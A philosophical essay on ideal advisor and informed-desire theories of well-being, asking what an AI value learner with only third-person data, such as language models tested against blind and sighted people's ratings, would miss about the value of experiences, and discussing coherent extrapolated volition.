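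Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the related argument that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to be. He proposes counting a person's ideals among her motives. The tactless woman may already wish she were more considerate, and that wish gives her a reason to listen to a more considerate advisor. If she has no such wish, Rosati's objection stands.

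### Settling for a less informed advisor

Norlin suggests that Rosati could accept a theory in which full information means only everything the person is *capable* of knowing. The advisor would then not have to become a chameleon. But this theory would have an odd result for the woman with achromatopsia, who is deciding whether to have a treatment that could make her capable of knowing what colour is like. Before the treatment she may be incapable of knowing this, so colour's appearance would not bear on her good, but it would if the treatment worked.

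Another way to lower the standard is to let the advisor make mistakes. Stephen Campbell proposed in 2006 that the advisor compare lives two at a time and produce a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People often make rough comparisons like this, and can easily judge that a day with a good book is better than a day in a dentist's chair. If the advisor's verdicts on the monk and the gambler still conflict, perhaps neither life is better. This answer is sensible if such conflicts are rare, but if they affect most of the choices people find hard, the theory will give no guidance where people need it.

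Anton Tupa, in a dissertation from the same year, argued that an advisor could judge a life perfectly from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. He could not see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. The case of Nora, the doctor who has never felt pain, gives him some support, because she has good reason to believe that pain is bad. But she relies on patients who have felt it. Tupa's advisor could likewise rely on facts about how the client would respond to each life if she lived it. The advisor would then be well informed about the client's verdicts, but the client would still be the one judging, and we would still have to decide which of her responses counts when they conflict.

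People who doubt that humans can take up an ideal observer's standpoint also ask how anyone could use such a theory. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we only have to predict the observer's reactions, just as we can predict what a bat will do without navigating by sonar ourselves. The observer's reaction to a white lie might in principle depend on the weather on a distant planet, but we have no reason to think so, and we can be confident that it would disapprove of torture. Kawall adds that these theories are accounts of what makes an action right, not instructions to imitate an omniscient being.

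This is a good answer to the worry about access, but it doesn't answer Rosati, because if no such advisor could exist, there are no reactions to predict. Predictions about bats are also easier to check, since we can release a bat and watch it but can't observe a fully informed version of the client. The best available test is to ask people who have had the treatment, each of whom knows only a small part of what the theory requires.

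### Why idealise desires at all?

David Enoch's 2005 paper "Why Idealize?" raises a more basic difficulty for theories on which the advisor's wishes *fix* a person's good. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time does not depend on your watch. If it were ten o'clock *because* your watch showed ten, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, if the advisor's wishes only reveal what is good for you, it makes sense to want the advisor well informed. But if desires make things good, these theories need another reason to use the advisor's desires instead of the ones people actually have.

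The obvious reason to appeal to improved desires is that actual ones give the wrong results, as when Lonnie wants milk. Enoch accepts that improved desires do better, but says a theory needs some rationale besides matching the answers we already believe. Sobel replies that nobody designing a theory just to match those answers would choose an advisor whose wishes are so hard to discover.

Lewis appealed to the ordinary practice of people who are unsure whether something would be good for them. They try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the desires they then have. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that imagination helps them detect a value that doesn't depend on those desires. He concedes that his objection does not apply to philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. As Sobel notes, Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their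 theories as revisions of this kind.

Sobel's simpler answer is that desires based on false ideas of a thing are not really desires for that thing. Eric may long to try Vegemite because his friends told him that it is sweet and tastes of liquorice. In a sense he wants Vegemite, but only as he falsely imagines it. If we think that getting what you want is good for you, we should look for desires that respond to what the options are really like. So there is an independent fact for the advisor to get right, but it concerns what an option would be like, not how good it would be.

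Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers vary the order of the flavours, have her cleanse her palate between them, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They can choose these precautions without knowing which flavour will win or assuming that one ought to win.

If Sobel is right, knowing what an experience is like is central to these theories. He includes "an accurate phenomenological impression of what an option would be like" among the facts the advisor needs. An advisor who had every report but no such impression would lack what was supposed to give her desires authority. Sobel accepts that a theory that cannot provide a perfect forecast loses this rationale, which makes his 1994 objections more serious. He does not claim to have answered them, though by 2009 he considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available.

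A referee for Sobel's article suggested that the taster had all along wanted a flavour she would enjoy. In that case, she learns from the test only how to satisfy a desire she already has. Donald Hubin has defended a theory of this kind, based on what people actually want for its own sake. Sobel answers that Enoch cannot use this point, since Enoch thinks that Hubin's theory needs a special justification too. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but Hubin's theory remains a rival. An advisor would also need to know less under Hubin's theory. If the woman with achromatopsia wants a more enjoyable life for its own sake, the scientist needs only a good estimate of how much she would enjoy colour.

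Sobel's rationale also does not guarantee a single answer. It gives us a reason to ignore Eric's desire for Vegemite, since he is wrong about the taste, but no way to choose between the painter's desires unless he was wrong about colour on one of the two occasions. A person may see an option accurately both times and still want it only once, because of what happened to him in between.

### A being that knows what everything is like

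Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of religion, thinks God has the knowledge that Sobel and Rosati think no advisor could have. She calls it *omnisubjectivity*. Under her 2013 definition, which Green (2026) quotes in *Omnisubjectivity, counteractuals, and relating perfectly to subjectivity*, God grasps "with perfect accuracy and completeness every conscious state of every creature" from the creature's own first-person perspective. For example, God would know what it is like to be an aardvark and what it was like to be Hitler.

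Zagzebski's argument starts from Mary, who, while in her room, does not know what it is like for other people to see red. If God were in her position, we could conceive of a more perfect knower, one that knew everything God knows and also knew this. Zagzebski concludes that knowing all the *objective* facts is not enough for a perfect knower, because there is also subjectivity, or consciousness as the subject experiences it.

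Accounts of phenomenal knowledge disagree about whether a being could know every fact and still not know what it is like to see red. On the new-fact view it could not, because how red looks is one of the facts. On the old-fact view it could, since it might lack only a way of thinking about a fact it knew. Lewis would also say it could, because such a being would have all the information there is but be unable to imagine red, which looks more like a limit on its power than on its omniscience. Conee could say that the being had never been acquainted with red. Zagzebski's argument does not decide between these accounts, because a perfect being presumably would not lack a fact, an ability or acquaintance. It does show that "omniscient" is too imprecise a condition for an ideal observer until we say which of these it includes.

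Zagzebski's main proposal for how God could have this knowledge is that God empathises perfectly, imagining each creature's conscious states so accurately that God has a complete copy of them. She objects to the alternative, that God perceives these states, because observing a pain is different from feeling it, so perception would not give God the feeling itself. Perception also seems unable to give God this knowledge about what she calls *counteractual* beings, who could have existed but do not, or about unrealised versions of actual people. Green's example of the latter is a modest man called Harold, who might have had blue hair. In her 2023 book, Zagzebski holds that God knows what being blue-haired Harold would be like, although there is no such person to perceive.

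Green thinks these claims are in tension. If knowing a feeling requires direct contact with it, imagination is a strange way to gain that knowledge, because people imagine in the same way whether or not anyone has the feeling. He describes a mother who learns by telephone that her five-year-old has fallen off a trampoline and broken her arm. She imagines the fall, and then imagines worse falls that did not happen. She cannot tell from the imagining alone which fall was real. Zagzebski worries that, on her model, God might relate to her just as God relates to somebody who does not exist, but she answers that God loves only actual people in the way one loves a person. Green's own solution is that God has something like perception of other people combined with something like introspection.

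Most of the lives an ideal advisor needs to know about are never lived. The woman with achromatopsia, for example, will either have the treatment or not. If knowing what a life is like requires contact with someone's actual experience of it, not even God could know what the life she turns down would have been like, and no advisor could compare her options. If accurate imagining is enough, nobody needs to have lived either life for an advisor to compare them. Theories of the ideal advisor therefore need something like Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, even if acquaintance in Russell's sense is a better account of what people gain from their own experiences.

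Zagzebski's God might also escape Rosati's objection. Zagzebski says that having a feeling in imagination is not the same as having the feeling, so God could fully imagine both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one without becoming either sort of person. God would then have an independent personality from which to prefer one life to the other. God's preference might be an excellent guide to what is good for the woman, if there is already a fact about that for God to know. But it is much harder to see why God's preference should *make* anything good for her, since full-information theories gave the advisor that authority because it was supposed to be a version of her.

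## What a value learner with only third-person data would miss

Unlike Zagzebski's God, who knows every life from the inside, a value learner with only third-person data knows lives only through what people do and say, how they rate things, and what scanners record in their brains. Suppose the woman with achromatopsia asks such a system whether she should have gene therapy. It may not know whether the benefits last ten years, because surgeons have treated only a few dozen people. It may also not know how red would look to her. It could learn how long the benefits last from longer trials, but it is much less clear that it could learn how red would look to her from any third-person data.

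A system that makes mistakes about colours or smells may have too little data, just as a colour-blind scientist may be wrong about a trial because he has not read the results. People tend to confuse this with ignorance that comes from never having seen or smelled anything. One way to tell the two apart is to give the system more data of the same kind. If it then makes fewer mistakes, it did not need the experience to avoid the ones it stopped making.

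### What blind people know about colour and appearance

John Locke thought that a blind man could learn that marigolds are yellow and still take yellow to be a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth, and a group of sighted adults, to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, the two groups' agreement about which animals belonged together was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put pigs with flamingos and polar bears with swans, but blind people did not.

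Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. If they mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. Someone who knows that a pigeon is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is grey. A friend could close this gap in a few minutes by reading out a list of animals and their colours. A value learner trained on most of what people have written would already have many such lists.

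Blind people understand colour better when they can reason about why things have the colours they do. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a 2021 study that compared how blind and sighted people understand colour. The blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). They also made inferences about new objects much as sighted people did. Marina Bedny, the senior author, concluded that talking to people teaches the blind more about how colour works than about the colours of particular things.

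Blind people pick up some surprisingly subtle associations. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, and *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life do too, though less strongly. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) compared how blind and sighted people mime things and list their features, and found that the two groups share a great deal of knowledge but differ most on animals.

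Mary could pass all of these tests in her black-and-white room, because her lessons could teach her which things are red, why they are red and what people associate with red. The tests are also easier for blind people than for a system with no experiences at all. Blind people can touch a banana and enjoy eating it, much as people who have never felt pain may still know grief and fear.

### What language models know about sensations and feelings

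Large language models, which are AI systems trained mainly on text, are closer to a learner with only third-person data. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2023 rate thousands of English words and compared their ratings with people's. The models did very well on valence, which is how good or bad people consider the thing a word stands for. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. For ratings of how exciting or calming things are, the correlation was 0.64 for both.

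The models were much worse at rating how strongly people experience things through each sense or through moving parts of the body. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of such a gap in 16 of 28 comparisons for general qualities such as valence and size, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of those sensory and movement results came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. Google's Gemini had none, although it had also learned from images.

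These models are best at predicting valence, which is encouraging because a value learner needs to know what is good and bad for people. But a learner could know that people think well of flowers and still be far from knowing how good it would be for one woman to see them in colour.

Later work suggests that the models' trouble with the senses comes largely from a lack of suitable data. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model, extra training on people's ratings of 2,358 words. They measured how closely its judgments matched people's about which words are alike in their sensory and bodily qualities. Agreement rose from 0.192 to 0.724, even though the model had still never tasted or touched anything.

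Agreement about taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56, probably because people rate most words close to zero for taste, which gives a model little to learn from. When Wu and colleagues used questions and answers about the senses for the extra training, the model's ratings hardly improved, so what it learned seems to have depended partly on the form of the task.

Models may also fail to use information they have learned. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models in two ways. When they asked the models to rate how closely words relate to things like emotion, touch and morality, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, while two groups of people would agree at about 0.89. When they asked the models to list what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", no model's agreement with people exceeded 0.37, whereas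 groups of people agree at more than 0.9. The models' lists included emotions and inner states much less often than people's did. Larger models produced more human-like ratings but not more human-like lists.

Someone who asks a value learner for advice about a choice might get a list of main considerations that leaves out loneliness, even if the system knows that the choice often leads to loneliness and would say so if she asked. Its designers could have it check for a standard set of feelings, but this would only help with the feelings they had thought of.

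Smell is a harder test, because people write relatively little about how things smell. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) put 1,010 questions to 21 versions of various models. Given the names of two chemicals, the models correctly identified which one people find more pleasant 70 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models' ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's at about 0.60. The models scored about 7 percentage points lower overall when given a chemical's structure instead of its name, which suggests that they mostly draw on what people have written about the chemical. They almost always failed to recognise that two mixtures smell alike if the mixtures shared few molecules.

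A purpose-built system can do better with mixtures. Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, had a language model describe the smells of about 1,200 foods, spices and drinks. They then trained a much simpler model to predict from lists of molecules which descriptions would be similar. For foods outside its training data, its predictions correlated with the actual similarities at 0.545, and at 0.432 for pairs with no molecules in common. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the descriptions came from a language model, not from people who had smelled the foods. But the simpler model also grouped single molecules in a way that partly matched people's descriptions.

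These studies all measure agreement with what people say. A system that predicted every human rating would get a perfect score, but philosophers could still disagree about whether it knew how coffee smells, just as they disagree about Mary. Tests of this kind therefore cannot detect ignorance that would remain even with complete third-person data.

### Which evaluative facts complete data would leave out

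Suppose a value learner has complete third-person data. It knows every physical fact about every person, including what each would say and do in any situation, and it reasons without error. Suppose also that somebody has told it which theory of value is correct. This is a large assumption if Sinhababu is right that people can discover the correct theory only through introspection, but it lets us ask what else the learner would lack.

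What the learner would miss depends on the theory of value as well as the account of phenomenal knowledge. Unlike hedonism and informed-desire theories, such as the full-information theory, *objective list* theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list might include knowledge, friendship and the experience of beauty.

The table shows whether the learner would miss an evaluative fact, meaning a fact about how good or bad something is.

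| What people gain by having an experience | Hedonism | Informed desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a new fact | Yes, if the physical facts leave open how pleasant the experience is | No, if what a person would want shows in what she would say and do | Yes, if the list includes experiences that are good because of how they feel |
| A new concept of an old fact | No, but it may not realise that a certain brain state is a pleasure | No, since it can predict her wishes without having her concepts | No, but it may not realise that a certain brain state is an experience on the list |
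| Abilities | No, though it cannot imagine the pleasure | No, since it can work out what she would want if she imagined her options | No, though it cannot imagine the experiences on the list |
| Acquaintance | No, though it may lack the best evidence that pleasure is good | No, since it can work out what she would want once she was acquainted with her options | No, though it is not acquainted with the experiences on the list |

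Every "yes" is in the top row, and each depends on a further condition. So someone who thinks the learner would miss a fact about value has to defend both the new-fact view and a theory on which value depends on how experiences feel.

The new-fact view does not also produce a "yes" for informed desire, because Ruth says and does the same things in V1 and V2, the two physically identical possibilities in which Vegemite tastes different to her. If wanting something is a matter of what a person is disposed to say and do, she wants the same things in both. The learner does not know how Vegemite tastes to her, but it knows what she would want, and on the informed-desire theory nothing else affects her good. A dualist might reply that desires also have a felt side, so what Ruth wants depends on the taste. He would then have to accept that Ruth could want to avoid Vegemite while behaving in every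 way like someone who loves it.

In the second row, people's reports are very important. A learner with only neuroscience might know everything about the brain state of someone enjoying a meal and never realise that the state was enjoyment. Hearing people say that they are enjoying the meal would let the learner connect the word with the state. If Ball is right that people can share a concept by using a word as others do, the learner might even share their concept of enjoyment.

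The last row assumes that acquaintance does not rule out any possibilities. If it does rule some out, as Giustina's account allows, people also learn new facts through acquaintance, and the top row applies. Acquaintance with colour might also be good for people in itself, as having friends is. The learner could know this about the woman with achromatopsia, and recommend the treatment for that reason, without being acquainted with colour.

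### What the missing fact would be worth

Suppose that the new-fact view and hedonism are both true, and that complete third-person data leave two possibilities for how seeing colour would feel to the woman. The treatment is worth +10 to her in one and −2 in the other, and going without it is worth 0. The data give no reason to consider either possibility more likely, so the learner assigns each a probability of one half.

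- **If the learner has to choose now**, the expected value of the treatment is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−2) = 4. This is more than 0, so it recommends the treatment.
- **If it could first find out which possibility holds**, it would recommend the treatment only in the good case. The expected value would be ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The missing fact is worth 5 − 4 = 1, because it has an even chance of saving her from a loss of 2.

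Some missing facts about value make no difference to a person's choice. If the worse possibility were worth +2 instead of −2, the learner would recommend the treatment in either case. It still would not know how good the treatment was for her, but that would not make her choice any worse.

The fact's worth also depends on the probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the treatment is worth +10, and suppose it is otherwise worth −2, as before. If *p* is at least 1/6, the learner recommends the treatment, and the fact is worth 2(1 − *p*). If *p* is lower, the learner advises against the treatment, and the fact is worth 10*p*. The fact is worth the most, about 1.67, when *p* is 1/6.

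The figure is 0 on the ability hypothesis, because Lewis denied that complete physical data could leave two such possibilities open. The data would therefore show whether the treatment was worth +10 or −2. The figure is also 0 if people gain only acquaintance, provided that acquaintance rules out no possibilities. On any of these views, a real learner with results from a few dozen patients might still be unsure between +10 and −2, and another trial would then be worth up to 1.

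The old-fact view is harder to classify. Only one of the two possibilities is real, but a learner that could not connect its neuroscience with people's feelings might treat both as open. If it did, it would gain 1 on average by making the connection, even though it would learn no new fact. Similarly, someone who knows that Hesperus is a planet might lose a bet by denying that Phosphorus is one. With complete data, the learner would also have the patients' reports, which would probably be enough to make the connection.

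Even if the new-fact view is true, probably no one could use the missing fact. If the two possibilities are physically alike, the woman will say and do the same things in both after she has seen colour, so she cannot warn the next patient in one and encourage him in the other. Only a chooser outside the physical world, such as God, could act on the difference. If instead feelings do affect what people do, as a dualist could say, then earlier patients would have behaved differently in the two possibilities, and complete third-person data would show which one was actual.

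It is also hard to believe that both values are possible. Suppose that in both possibilities the woman says she loves the colours and buys brighter curtains, but in the second, the experience she has while doing so is, on balance, unpleasant. Someone who finds this absurd can still believe that the physical facts don't determine how red looks. But he should accept that they determine how pleasant it is to see red, in which case a hedonist learner would not miss any fact about value.

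### Predicting a verdict and giving one

A man with no sense of smell could choose wine for a friend using his knowledge of grapes, soils and vintages and a record of every bottle she has praised or left unfinished. He may predict better than she could which new bottle she will like. But when he calls a wine excellent, he is reporting what she would think of it, because he has no opinion of his own about how it tastes.

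A value learner without experiences would be in the same position as Ruth before she tastes Vegemite. It might calculate what Lewis's ideal valuer would value without being qualified to make that judgment itself.

This distinction has affected how researchers word their questions. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) had 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each of 100 things through each sense. The questions in earlier studies were about how strongly "you" experience things. Speed and colleagues asked about "people" instead because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for sight. The average rating for sight was 4.09 among the blind participants and 4.36 among the sighted ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

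Xu and colleagues had to make a similar change. When they asked language models how strongly the models experienced things, they got replies that the models had no biological body and could not sense anything, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experience those things instead. High scores in both studies therefore show that a respondent can predict others' experiences, not that the respondent has similar ones.

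Good predictions are enough for many purposes. The friend gets wine that she likes, and the woman with achromatopsia would welcome an accurate forecast of how she will feel about the treatment in a year. But predicting what people value does not give a learner the goal of providing it. Nora knows that pain is bad, but she works to relieve it because she cares about her patients. A learner could make the same predictions and use them to hurt people, so its designers have to give it the right aim as well as the right information.

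Predicting a person's reactions also does not settle which of those reactions should count. A learner could confidently predict that most people would strongly want heroin after taking it for a month, but that desire would be a poor reason to give them heroin.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A 2004 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky depends on predictions of this kind. He suggested that a powerful AI should start by working out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. The AI would predict what people would want after such changes and be guided by the wishes they agreed on.

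In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) ask whether the objections to ideal advisors also count against this proposal. To extrapolate humanity's volition, an AI might first have to extrapolate each individual's volition, which is much like consulting an ideal advisor for each person. But they point out that philosophers usually offer ideal advisor theories as accounts of what it *is* for something to be good for a person, so these theories need a plausible answer in every case. An extrapolated volition only has to help an AI *find out* what is good for people, so it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

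They consider a method that draws on an idea of Nick Bostrom's. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. This would avoid some of Sobel's difficulties, because no single advisor has to live every life in turn and forget each one, and voting is a way to settle conflicts between the monk and the gambler.

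Muehlhauser and Williamson admit other difficulties. No member of the parliament has had all the experiences needed to compare its own life with every other possible life, so members may overvalue or undervalue parts of their own. If most possible paths would drive the person insane, selecting members at random could result in "a vote by the mad". The simulated people might also be moral agents, in which case the designers would have responsibilities towards them.

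The worry about moral agents and the question of phenomenal knowledge both depend on whether the simulated people have experiences. If they do, the AI can rely on more than third-person data. It can ask a simulated version of the woman who has really seen colour how good it was. But a simulated version who goes through a terrible illness to find out how bad it is would suffer. If the simulated people have no experiences, nobody suffers, but the AI is only using them to predict what real people would say.

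In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky said that the AI's model of possible lives should be abstract, so that it does not create people by accident. The heroin example is also his. He did not want his predicted craving as an addict to count as a reason to give him the drug, so he preferred to have his present values judge his possible future experiences. But he admitted he had no good idea how a volition could have values about conscious experiences "without that volition itself being a bearer of conscious experiences". He compared this to accurately modelling things getting wet without modelling any water.

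How serious this difficulty is depends on what the volition has to do. If it only has to know how good various experiences would be, complete data would be enough, except perhaps on the new-fact view. If it has to value them in Lewis's sense, it must imagine them vividly, and Cath thinks that an accurate imagining shares some felt qualities with the experience itself. If that is right, a volition with no experiences could not do it. But the volition may not need its own values about experiences. It could predict what people would value if they imagined their options accurately and act on that prediction, just as the man with no sense of smell buys good wine for his friend.

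It may still be hard to make the predictions without creating experiences. A simulated storm contains no real water, but if pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, a sufficiently detailed simulation of someone in pain might contain real pain. An AI that avoided such simulations would have to use rougher models, which might make its predictions less accurate. It would then lack knowledge that it could get only by running those simulations.

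### Learners with experiences of their own

A learner that had experiences would not be limited to third-person data. Whether any AI system has experiences is a separate question, and what such systems say is poor evidence either way. The models that correctly told Xu and colleagues they had no body had learned their answers from text and human feedback, and a system with experiences might have learned the same answer.

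Even if a learner had experiences, they might not help it much in understanding human ones. A system that found it unpleasant to contradict itself would know something about unpleasantness, which might help it understand why pain is bad, as seasickness helps Nora. It might still know no more about how red looks than a zoologist knows about what sonar is like for a bat. If some of its experiences did resemble human ones, it could be like Marianna, who had seen blue but could not tell which of her experiences other people have when they look at the sky. It would use the word "blue" correctly because it had learned the word from people, but this would not show that it associated the word with the right experience.

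If hedonism is true, things could also go well or badly for such a learner. If it found some of its work unpleasant, its designers would have to consider how bad the work was for it as well as how useful its advice was to other people. They would have to judge experiences they had never had, using only third-person data.
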